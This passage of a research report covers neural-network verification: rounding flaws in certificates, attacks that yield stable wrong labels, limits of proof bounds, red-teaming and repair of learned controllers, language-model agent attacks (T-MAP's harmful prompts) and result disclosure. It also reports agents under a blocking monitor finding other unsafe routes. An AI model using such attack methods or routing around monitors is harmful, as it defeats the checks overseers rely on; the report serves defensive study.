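where E limits the total effect of rounding on the margin, both at x and at every input within ε of it. The new test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified no inputs at all for the three altered networks. It costs some certificates on honest networks, because E has to allow for the worst case. Part of this loss is avoidable if the developer also runs the network at 64-bit precision and measures how large the errors actually are. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

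| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding takes up more of the margin there. The photographs have more input numbers, and those numbers are larger relative to the small budget. The size of the network isn't the cause, since the 62-class character classifier has the same design and lost little. ERAN, the only comparable public tool Murray knew of, lost far more. The share of photographs it both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.3 to 3.0 per cent once it allowed for 32-bit rounding, even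 though Murray's setup counted only part of that rounding.

Murray's method takes milliseconds per input, but it covers only simple fully connected networks and assumes that the processor rounds every operation separately in the standard way. Many graphics processors combine operations or use their own routines, and Murray leaves these cases to future work. Neither tool certified anything at 16-bit precision.

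Another option is to verify the program code, which specifies the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs and the wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving the tools explicit code for mathematical functions made little difference.

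A developer can also change the network so that rounding can't affect the result. In a fixed-point network, every number is a whole multiple of a small step. Adding these numbers gives the same answer in any order, provided the total is not too large for the format. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that works on ordinary hardware. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. A computed value of 0.7231 becomes 0.72 on every machine. This makes verification sound and complete, but the network must perform well with coarse numbers. Researchers have studied robust training much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

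Developers can instead make the deployed system use a fixed order of operations. According to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations without requiring identical results on every machine, this slows the system significantly and takes considerable engineering work.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certified radius shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. An attacker can therefore use a change much larger than the radius to move the input deep into a region where the model's answer is stable but wrong.

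In *Breaking certified defenses*, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein introduced the Shadow Attack, which alters a photograph in ways that are hard to notice. It favours smooth changes that affect red, green and blue equally, so parts of the photograph seem to be in slightly different light. In one example, the model labels a black swan as a hook and issues a large certificate for that label. Against smoothed classifiers, the attack looks for a change that works on average across many noisy copies of the image, so that most of them receive the same wrong label.

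The table compares the average certified radius of unaltered images with that of the mislabelled ones, where σ is the amount of smoothing noise.

| Images | σ | Unaltered | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
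| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted images with large certificates would have trusted the attacker's images more than genuine ones. The paper describes the false certificates as generally larger on average, but on ImageNet with more noise they were clearly smaller. To save time, the attack on ImageNet tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, so a more thorough search might have found larger certificates.

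The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 classifiers certified with interval bounds. With a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, the models certified a wrong label for about 33 per cent of the altered images, but certified the right label for only 28 or 29 per cent of the unaltered ones.

The attacker must control the input and, for this method, know the weights, but doesn't have to alter the network, so an honest maker's system is just as exposed as a dishonest one's. An equivalent attack on a robot would use false lidar readings to make an occupied corridor look clearly empty. The decision to move forward would then be very stable and have a large certificate.

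A property that names the required action avoids part of this problem. If a verifier proves that the robot never chooses "forward" when the middle beam reads less than 50 centimetres, the proof covers whether the action is right, not just whether it is stable. But the property still depends on the sensor reading rather than on the obstacle. A glass door can let the laser through, so the robot could satisfy the property and still drive into the door.

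### Attacks outside the budget or the model

The budget in a robustness proof is chosen for mathematical convenience as much as to describe real attackers. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), lists three ways to measure it: the sum of all the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single change.

Each measure excludes changes that a real attacker could easily make. For example, one of Murray's certificates for a 784-pixel digit image has a budget of 0.3 under the square-root measure. It covers a change of 0.3 to a single pixel, but if the attacker changes every pixel equally, it covers only 0.3/√784, or about 0.011 per pixel, which is less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. Making the whole image 4 levels brighter therefore falls outside the guarantee, although few people would notice the change.

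The robot's budget of 5 centimetres per beam has the opposite weakness. It allows small errors in every beam at once, but not a large error in any one beam. Someone who covers part of the sensor with tape could change a few readings by several metres, and the proof does not cover what the robot would do then. This attacker needs physical access to the sensor but no knowledge of the network.

Proofs about behaviour over time also depend on the equations that describe the environment. In the contest's tasks on safety certificates, for example, a proof holds for the real system only if that system moves as the equations predict.

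Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and the model assumes that it can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It then needs 1 metre to stop, so a policy that starts braking 1.2 metres from an obstacle is provably safe. On a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, stopping takes 2 metres and the robot crashes. An attacker can lengthen the stopping distance by spilling water or adding a heavy load, without touching the sensors, the policy's weights or the computer, and the same can happen by accident.

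The property itself may also leave something out. A proof that the robot never drives into a stationary obstacle doesn't cover a trolley somebody pushes into its path. The aircraft analyses described earlier have a similar limit, because they assume the intruder flies straight.

An honest developer can reduce this risk by proving safety for a wider range of conditions, such as every braking strength between 1 and 2 metres per second squared. An attacker then has to push conditions further from normal before the proof stops applying. The policy in the example would fail verification over this range, and the developer would have to make it brake earlier or drive more slowly. A wider range also makes verification harder and can produce spurious counterexamples.

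## Using verifiers for red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before an outsider does. For a learned policy, a red team can use simulation, gradient attacks, solvers, model checkers and reachability analysis. The order in which a team uses these methods matters because they differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what their results establish.

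### A working order

1. **Run cheap attacks.** The team starts with random simulation, gradient attacks and guided test generation. Any failure that turns up is real, at least in the simulator. If none does, the team can claim only that these methods found no attack with this much effort.
2. **Run a verifier on what survives.** The verifier needs a written property, a set of allowed inputs and, for behaviour over time, a model of the environment. It returns a proof within those bounds, a candidate failure or no answer.
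3. **Replay each candidate.** The team runs it on the deployed network and on the most accurate simulator available. If the failure occurs again, the team can claim that the policy fails under these exact conditions.
4. **Judge whether the failure could really occur.** Somebody who knows the deployment decides whether an accident or an attacker could produce the conditions. The team should write down the reasons, because a new sensor or a new site can overturn them.
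5. **Repair the policy.** At this point the team can claim only that the known failure is gone.
6. **Verify the whole property again.** A repair can cause new failures, as when training a simulated taxi against one attack left it exposed to all the others. A new proof over the full set of inputs is needed before the team can call the repaired policy safe within the bounds.

Starting with the verifier would waste computing time on failures that faster methods find in seconds. It also can't be relied on to find every failure those methods miss. BaB-Attack's solver search, for example, broke fewer than 3 per cent of the images that faster attacks had failed to break.

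### Testing tools for the first stage

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present a free tool for the first stage. Most simulators for training policies have two standard functions, one that starts a new run and one that carries out an action. Gimitest wraps both, so a tester can change the starting conditions, the physics or the observations without rewriting the simulator. It supports three kinds of test, which the paper illustrates with a policy that lands a spaceship:

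- **Search-based testing** looks for starting conditions in which the policy fails, such as a high altitude with little fuel.
- **Metamorphic testing** is for cases where nobody knows the right action. The tester specifies how behaviour should change instead. If gravity increases, for example, the ship should use more thrust. A violation reveals a fault, but passing the test doesn't prove the policy correct.
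- **Adversarial testing** falsifies observations, for example by reporting too high an altitude so that the ship fires its engine too late.

The tool works for single agents and for teams, and it can log every run. It can also use GPT-4 to read a simulator's source code, pick out parameters such as gravity, and write tests that vary them.

Unlike COOL-MC, Gimitest needs only a simulator and can handle continuous states, but it reports only the failures its tests reach. Users must also supply the search method, which is built into MDPFuzz and ReGuard, so a run that finds no failures is only as convincing as the method they chose.

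### Three results to report separately

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) tested neural controllers for several simulated tasks, first with ordinary runs and then with reachability analysis. In Car2D, a car steers past two obstacles to a goal. In Docking2D, a vehicle has to approach a docking point safely. The table shows the results for starting points inside the region the proof was meant to cover. The last column gives the size of the repair that made a proof possible, measured in cells, which are small regions of the state space where the controller always takes the same action.

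| Controller | Unsafe runs in simulation | First verification | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car2D | 0 of 1,000 | No proof | 39 |
| Docking2D, first | None | No proof | 5 |
| Docking2D, second | None | Proved | 0 |
| Docking2D, third | 24.1% | No proof | 3,309 |

Simulation found no attack on the Car2D controller, but reachability analysis found a possible safety violation at the third step, so "no attack found" and "unknown" are both accurate. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the regions flagged by the analysis are rare failures that sampling missed or false alarms caused by its approximation.

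If a controller completes a thousand runs from random starting points without failing, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such runs. This bound doesn't apply when an attacker can choose the starting point.

A safety proof needs to be reported with its bounds, because readers would otherwise expect the controller to be safe outside them too. The second docking controller was provably safe from the chosen starting region, but in 1,000 runs from a wider starting circle it was unsafe 4.4 per cent of the time.

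Each result therefore needs different details:

- **No attack found:** the methods, the number of runs and the budgets.
- **Unknown:** the time limit, and whether the verifier ran out of time or stopped at a suspicious region that it could not confirm.
- **Proved within these bounds:** the property, the allowed inputs, the number of steps and the environment model.

If a team counts a verifier's "unknown" results as "no attack found", it hides the cases where the verifier's output gave a specific reason to suspect an attack. Counting them as "proved" is worse, because every timeout is then reported as a guarantee.

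### Repair guided by failed proofs

The action that causes a crash may come many steps before it. A robot that needs 1 metre to stop and is 80 centimetres from a wall will hit it whatever it does next, so changing its last decision is useless. The repair method of Kresse and colleagues, ReachECO, works backwards to the last point where a different action would have helped:

1. Starting from the allowed starting states, it computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach at each step.
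2. If a box may lead to an unsafe state, it looks for another action that is safe for the whole box.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer. It can also record regions from which no available action avoids a later failure, and treat them as unsafe from then on.
4. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy.
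5. It patches only the chosen cells, then resumes the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model for the stated number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. They also prove that the method always terminates, though it may return "unknown". The method will find a repair if a safe controller exists among the actions it searches, the approximation is precise enough to show that this controller is safe, and the constraint solver has enough time.

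The most detailed test was on cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making them safe did not reduce performance here. The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods, some of which received the full set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, while others received only the definition of a crash.

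| Method | Prior knowledge | Certified | Time (s) | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same controller type | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Local patch, ReLU network | Unavoidable crashes | Not checked | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO | Crashes only | Yes | 19 | 12.6% |
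| Further training (STLGym) | Crashes only | No | 47 | 41.4% |

The local patch changed the least behaviour, but this result comes from a single network that was safer to begin with, and the verifier could not handle the patched version. Retraining changed far more behaviour, and each change could introduce a new fault.

On Car2D, the repair changed 39 cells and took 42 seconds. A repair this small and quick is worth making even if nobody knows whether the failure was real, so a defender can sometimes skip the replay, but should not then report the 39 cells as 39 attacks. Repairs on Docking2D took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller because the analysis had to follow the vehicle for more than 850 steps. Even the 3,309 cells changed in the third docking controller were less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

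ReachECO works only on controllers that divide the state space into cells. Kresse and colleagues used a type of neural network that converts exactly into a logic circuit, so a developer with an ordinary network would have to train a replacement. The tasks also had few dimensions, and the researchers tailored the approximations to each task. For systems too complex to verify, runtime rules like ReGuard's can still correct known failures, but without a proof.

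### Policies and horizons within reach

Marzari and colleagues consider checks of a single decision the most mature, and standard network verifiers can run them directly on a trained policy. For debugging, they recommend solvers that return concrete counterexamples. For policies with many inputs, or for thousands of repeated checks, they recommend methods based on linear bounds. Guarantees over whole runs require reachability analysis or control theory, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps.

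Some newer tools map all the inputs on which a policy fails instead of returning just one. This helps to estimate how likely a failure is, because a policy is more likely to encounter a large failure region by chance than an isolated point. Exact mapping is very slow. On a small policy for vertical aircraft avoidance, it took 6,352 seconds, while the sampling-based tool RF-ProVe covered 90.5 per cent of the failure region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. RF-ProVe's result holds only with high probability, which is enough to set priorities but not to prove safety.

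Marzari and colleagues regard three kinds of policy as open problems. For policies with memory, a verifier has to work out which histories can occur. For teams of agents, it is unclear when checking each agent separately is enough. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use operations that don't break down into the straight-line pieces most verifiers rely on. In their survey, they compare a method that can bound a transformer's output for a single decision with others, but rate it as not ready for policies.

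### Transfer of solver-found attacks

A substitute network helps an attacker only if failures found in it also occur in the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how attacks made on one network often fool others, but that research concerns adversarial examples in general. No published study appears to have tested a solver's counterexample for one policy on another.

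The closest evidence comes from small image classifiers. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks with a hidden layer of 30 neurons each, ten on handwritten digits and ten on pictures of clothing. For every pair trained on the same data, they used a verifier to search for an altered image that both networks would mislabel. They did this for 200 images per pair, with six limits on how much the image could change, for a total of 108,000 checks.

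| Images | Verifier found a shared error | Best gradient attack found one |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31% | 10% |
| Clothing | 61% | 41% |

Independently trained networks share many weaknesses, and a solver can find some that a gradient attack misses. However, the gradient attacks tested were simple, and a stronger one might have found more of these weaknesses.

The verifier had the weights of both networks, so this is still not a test of transfer. It shows that the two networks often share an error, but not that a counterexample found for one will also work on the other. The networks in each pair also had the same design and training data, which made shared errors more likely. An attacker's substitute network might differ from the target in both.

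Solver-found attacks may even transfer worse than others. A solver can stop at the first input that breaks the property, which may lie only just across the boundary, where a slightly different network would still act correctly. An attacker could search for a failure with a larger margin, or for one input that fools several substitutes at once. Searching across several substitutes soon takes much more computing time. About 1 per cent of the digit checks on pairs timed out after two hours, whereas 35 per cent of checks on a full group of five networks timed out after 24 hours.

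### Who gains more

Defenders have to deal with every failure, while attackers need only one they can trigger. If the weights are public or stolen, both sides can run the same verifier on them and get the same counterexamples.

Nevertheless, defenders probably gain more from verifiers than attackers do. They have the weights and the best model of the environment, which most multi-step analyses require. They can also repair the failures they find, after which an attacker's copy of the counterexample no longer works. Finally, only defenders need to show that no failure exists within the bounds, which a verifier can do and a good search cannot. An attacker needs only one failure and can often find it by simulation or with gradients.

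This advantage depends on defenders acting first and being able to update the policy. If a manufacturer has built the policy into thousands of devices that nobody updates, a counterexample stays useful to an attacker for as long as the devices run. The advantage also shrinks as policies grow, because a verifier that runs out of time leaves the defender without a proof, while the attacker can still use methods that need less computation. No study appears to have measured this balance, so this assessment is a judgement based on how the methods work.

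### Language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Current red-teaming methods for them rely on search. *T-MAP* (2026) uses language models to write attack prompts, analyse the agent's tool calls and combine what worked. It keeps the best prompt for each of 64 combinations of risk and attack style. Against an agent running GPT-5-mini, an average of 57.8 per cent of these prompts led to the full harmful outcome across five sets of tools, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best rival method. Another language model judged the outcomes. When the search finds no attack, one may still exist.

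A few projects apply probabilistic model checking to a language model's behaviour. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents the model's outputs as a Markov chain in the modelling language PRISM, so a model checker can compute how likely a given property is to hold. *ProbGuard* (2025) builds its chain from records of an agent's actions. In one household example, the agent went on to turn on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives that step a probability of 16.85 per cent. Such estimates can warn of danger during normal use, but an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour also changes the probabilities.

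Most 2026 work that uses solvers avoids this problem by checking the tools and permissions around the model rather than the model itself. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which is about keeping customers' data separate on a shared system, assumes that the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what inputs. A guarantee that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

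*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies formal verification to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Each skill declares what it may do, such as reading files or using the network. In one part of the method, a solver checks every possible sequence of tool calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared permissions and a limit of eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences. The result is either a certificate that the skill stays within its permissions or a session in which it exceeds them. The certificate does not cover misuse of a permission the skill has, so an agent that may send email can still send the wrong one.

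*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) verifies the agent's plan instead. The agent writes down which tools it will call and under what conditions, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the company's rules. For example, Dafny would reject a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. In one airline test, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries.

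An agent can deviate from a verified plan. Verifying simple plans reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Violations fell to zero, across 207 tasks and four models, only when a monitor also checked each call and blocked those that broke a rule. The safety guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, while the plan mainly helps the agent finish its task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative.

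A monitor that only blocks unsafe actions can leave an agent useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the evidence for this and most of the field's other main findings as very weak, since each rests on only one or two studies.

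All these guarantees also depend on a correct formal translation of the rules. In one benchmark covered by the review, language models produced a correct formal version of a planning task only 25 to 34 per cent of the time. Soteria's developers checked their rules by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark, and still had to correct some while auditing the results. *MANTRA* (2026) looks for such errors by using a solver to compare a model of the tools with automatically generated compliance checks. It returns a sequence of calls on which the two disagree. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that run before each tool call and verifies those checks in advance.

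Some requirements cannot be translated into formal specifications. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a model checker can show that no tool call bypasses the permission check, but not that a permission reflects what the person who granted it intended.

A red team could combine the two approaches. A solver would list harmful sequences of tool calls that the permissions allow, and a search like T-MAP's would test whether anyone can get the model to carry them out. Even if the search fails, the permissions still allow the sequence, and the team can tighten them to block it.

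## What to publish from a verification

A developer who finishes verifying a policy can publish the verdict, the exact property checked, any certificates for particular inputs, traces of failures, a model of the environment, the network's weights and the tool used for the search. They can release each one separately, and some are far more useful to an attacker than others.

### Seven things a developer can release

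| Item | What an attacker gains | What others lose without it | Can outsiders reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Almost nothing | Users don't know whether a proof exists | Only with the weights and the property |
| Property and bounds | Hints about what the proof leaves out | Nobody can tell what "safe" covers | Partly, by guesswork |
| Certificates for individual inputs | A faster search for small changes | Users can't see which answers are stable | Yes, from the weights, or from label probabilities and the noise level |
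| Counterexample traces | A finished attack, if the attacker can create the conditions | Nobody can replay the failure or test a repair | Yes, with the weights and an environment model |
| Environment model | A simulator for planning attacks | Nobody can check the assumed physics | Often roughly, from measurements |
| Weights | Most of what a verifier needs | Outsiders can't repeat the proof | Roughly, with a substitute network |
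| Attack tool | Less programming work | Other developers can't test their own systems with it | Yes, from a published description |

The verdict is best published with the property that was checked, because "proved safe" means little without the starting region, the budget and the number of steps. One of the docking controllers, for example, was provably safe from one starting region but sometimes failed from a wider one. Publishing these bounds gives an attacker only a weak hint by showing where the proof stops, since someone who wants to disable a delivery robot can think of taping over its sensor without reading them.

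Whether the developer publishes the weights largely determines what else it can keep secret. Anyone with the weights and the property can run a free verifier to recompute the verdict, the certificates and the counterexamples for single decisions. Recomputing failures over many steps also requires an environment model. If the weights and the environment model are public, withholding a trace delays an attacker only by the search time, which was usually less than a minute for the aircraft networks. If the weights are secret, the trace may be the only thing an attacker still needs.

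### The case for confidential certificates

Cullen and colleagues expect users to see a certificate as a measure of confidence that a service should return with its answer. But an attacker can use the same number to decide how far to move the input next, so the researchers want developers to treat certificates and label probabilities as highly confidential and release only the label.

The proposal has to hide the probabilities as well as the certificate, because anyone who knows them and the noise level can compute the certificate. Cullen and colleagues concede that hiding the certificate alone would achieve nothing. They also accept that a determined attacker could still build a substitute model, though with much more effort, and they leave testing how well secrecy would protect a model to future work.

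The proposal matters most for services that answer queries from strangers. The attack uses a new certificate at every point it visits, so a published list of radii for test images would help an attacker only with the first jump from each image. The list would also show which images have the smallest radii and are probably the easiest to attack. A summary figure, such as the percentage of test images with a certificate at a given budget, does not reveal the individual radii or which images have the smallest ones.

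All the evidence for the proposal comes from image classifiers. A robot normally doesn't need to send certificates to strangers, so its developer can keep them confidential with little loss. Users of an online classifier would lose a measure of how stable its answer is, though that measure doesn't show whether the answer is right.

### The objection to secrecy

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on an attacker's ignorance. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key can be the secret part because its owner can easily replace it. A certificate follows from the model and the noise level, so the developer can't replace it without changing one of them.

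CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, similarly warned in a 2020 note on adversarial examples that hiding gradients from an attacker does not work once the attacker knows about the defence.

Cullen and colleagues used the same reasoning to justify publishing their attack and its code, arguing that any security gained by ignoring new attacks is illusory. This is consistent with their advice on certificates, because the attack works against many models and someone else could have discovered it, while a certificate concerns one model.

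Secrecy can only slow down attackers who lack the weights, and nobody appears to have measured by how much. Publishing doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Secrecy can also hide wrong proofs. As earlier sections described, several verifiers have "proved" false properties, and a classifier with a backdoor passed a complete verifier. Outsiders can catch such errors only if they can repeat the check. Otherwise, a buyer has to trust the developer, the verifier and the choice of property. Secrecy can add protection, but a safety claim shouldn't depend on it.

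### Two precedents for publication

Bak and Tran published detailed traces of the four aircraft collisions they found, and code and instructions for reproducing all the results. The networks were only a research prototype and their weights were already public, so withholding this material would have protected very little.

Publication made the work easier to check. According to the paper, the collisions in random simulations mostly involved slow intruders and fast unmanned aircraft. But the reported average speeds show the opposite, with 998 feet per second for the intruder and 133 for the unmanned aircraft. Anyone can rerun the simulations to find out which is right.

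The decision to publish would have been harder if the 45 networks had been in service. For the collision in which the turn comes too late, Bak and Tran suggest either a longer range or an advisory that forbids turning. Both would probably require retraining, the advisory because it adds an output to the networks. Publishing the traces immediately would have left aircraft exposed until the new networks were ready. The precedent therefore supports full release for prototypes but offers little guidance for systems in service.

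BaB-Attack, the solver-based attack on image classifiers, is a precedent for releasing a tool. Zhang and colleagues built it into α,β-CROWN, which anyone can download, and present it as a way to narrow the gap between what verifiers can prove and what attacks can break. Suppose a verifier proves 50 of 100 images safe and fast attacks break 35. The number of safe images is then between 50 and 65. If a stronger attack breaks three more, the upper limit falls to 62, and the developer has a more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

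Releasing BaB-Attack gave attackers little, because it is slow, needs the weights and rarely succeeds where faster attacks have failed. Removing it from α,β-CROWN wouldn't have made the verifier harmless, since α,β-CROWN returns counterexamples in normal use. However, BaB-Attack contains no information about any particular product. A tool released with a deployed robot's weights and an accurate model of its surroundings would raise the same concerns as publishing them on their own.

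### Disclosure rules for software and AI

Someone who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software usually tells the vendor first. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes the common practice of giving the vendor time to fix the problem before publication, but stresses that many disputes about disclosure have no single right answer. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the remedy, ideally a software patch.

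Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the numbers that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. When US rules require civilian federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in a national database that only includes flaws with a CVE number.

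The existing system for disclosing vulnerabilities can handle a programming error in a machine-learning library. It has been used much less often for flaws in an algorithm, which affect every product that uses the algorithm. CERT/CC's 2020 note treats adversarial examples as a flaw of this kind. It lists no vendors and offers no specific solution, only general measures such as training on altered inputs.

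A verifier's counterexample is more specific because it applies to one set of weights. It can also fit the broader definitions of a flaw proposed for AI. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has written that policy down. A counterexample would meet either definition if the learned policy also fails on replay and the property being checked describes what the system is supposed to do.

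Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and three accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients need to know this to judge how urgent a report is.

Longpre and colleagues' system, FLARE-AI, creates one report that the user can send to several developers, agencies and databases. It doesn't store reports centrally, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one possible recipient is CERT/CC, which can issue a CVE number and coordinate disclosure among the affected companies. The system makes it easier to decide where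 to send a report, but Longpre and colleagues leave disclosure deadlines to policymakers.

### Why patch deadlines fit retraining poorly

Disclosure deadlines of 45 or 90 days are common for software. They work best when a programmer can correct a mistake in a few lines of code and send every user the same update. Retraining a policy can introduce new failures, as it did with the simulated taxi, so the developer has to verify the full property again. If the proof fails, the developer has to retrain and verify once more. When a deadline is set on the day of the report, no one knows how many rounds this will take.

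Retraining can also be expensive and only partly effective. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers more robust. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, it needed additional training on more than a billion images, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The paper also reports that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

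These examples involve models much larger than most policies in this field. Small policies can be quicker to repair. ReachECO, for example, repaired and certified a simulated cruise controller in seconds. An ordinary patch deadline could suit such a system if the owner can install updates.

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the flaw or the vulnerable system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. For a learned policy, a mitigation such as a lower speed limit or a runtime rule may be ready long before a retrained network. A deadline could therefore have two stages. The developer would first publish a warning and a mitigation, then release the trace once the new policy has passed verification. The second stage would still need a final date, because a developer could otherwise withhold the trace indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

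Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to inform users as well as vendors, because users may have to manage a risk that the vendor cannot remove. They also recommend giving working attacks more priority. Security teams may need them to test models that have adapted to individual users, and attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. This argument for release is weaker when thousands of robots run identical weights, because an attack that works on one should work on the others under the same conditions.

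### Legal and certification duties

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers must also take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, and state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article does not require a formal proof or the publication of counterexamples, certificates or weights.

Recital 66 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions technical documentation, record-keeping and information for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes completed and recorded robustness test reports, though the checklist is the institute's interpretation, not law. A verification report could serve as such a record, and the property and bounds it states would be useful to deployers.

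The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

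These rules will not cover every policy. Under the amending regulation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that helps aircraft avoid each other qualifies, but a video-streaming controller that only improves performance does not.

Robots and aircraft also have their own rules. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must add the AI requirements for machinery to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A delivery robot would probably come under those rules. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components, but the existing aviation authorities remain responsible for certification.

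EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that this first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, for later. The ACAS Xu networks learned to copy a table, which is supervised learning, so the proposal covers their training method but not the methods used for many other policies in this field. A separate EASA guidance paper addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. EASA (2026) still listed that version of the paper as proposed in September 2026.

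### Four ways to release the results

| Option | Who can check the claim | What an attacker receives | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | All the items | Prototypes, and systems whose weights are already public |
| Delayed release | The developer at first, everyone later | A trace that still works on devices without the update | Systems that the developer can update |
| Release to an auditor | The auditor | Nothing, unless the files leak | Safety-critical systems in service |
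| Verdict and assumptions only | Nobody outside the company | Hints about the limits of the proof | A minimum for any system |

Full release allows the most scrutiny, and the precedents suggest that it does little harm when the weights are public and nobody depends on the system. For a product in service, releasing the results to an auditor is usually the better starting point. The auditor needs the weights, the property, the environment model and the traces, and should repeat the proof with a different verifier. The two tools should share as little software as possible, because one faulty library can cause false proofs in both. The auditor's copy of the files also gives thieves another target.

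Publishing only the verdict and its assumptions is better than publishing the verdict alone, but outsiders still have to trust the proof. The developer could easily add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the verified weights file. Lohn and Hoffman describe how software vendors publish such hashes so that users can detect changes to a patch. Without the developer having to publish the weights, an owner who can read the file on a device could use the hash to confirm that it is the same network, but not that the proof is correct.

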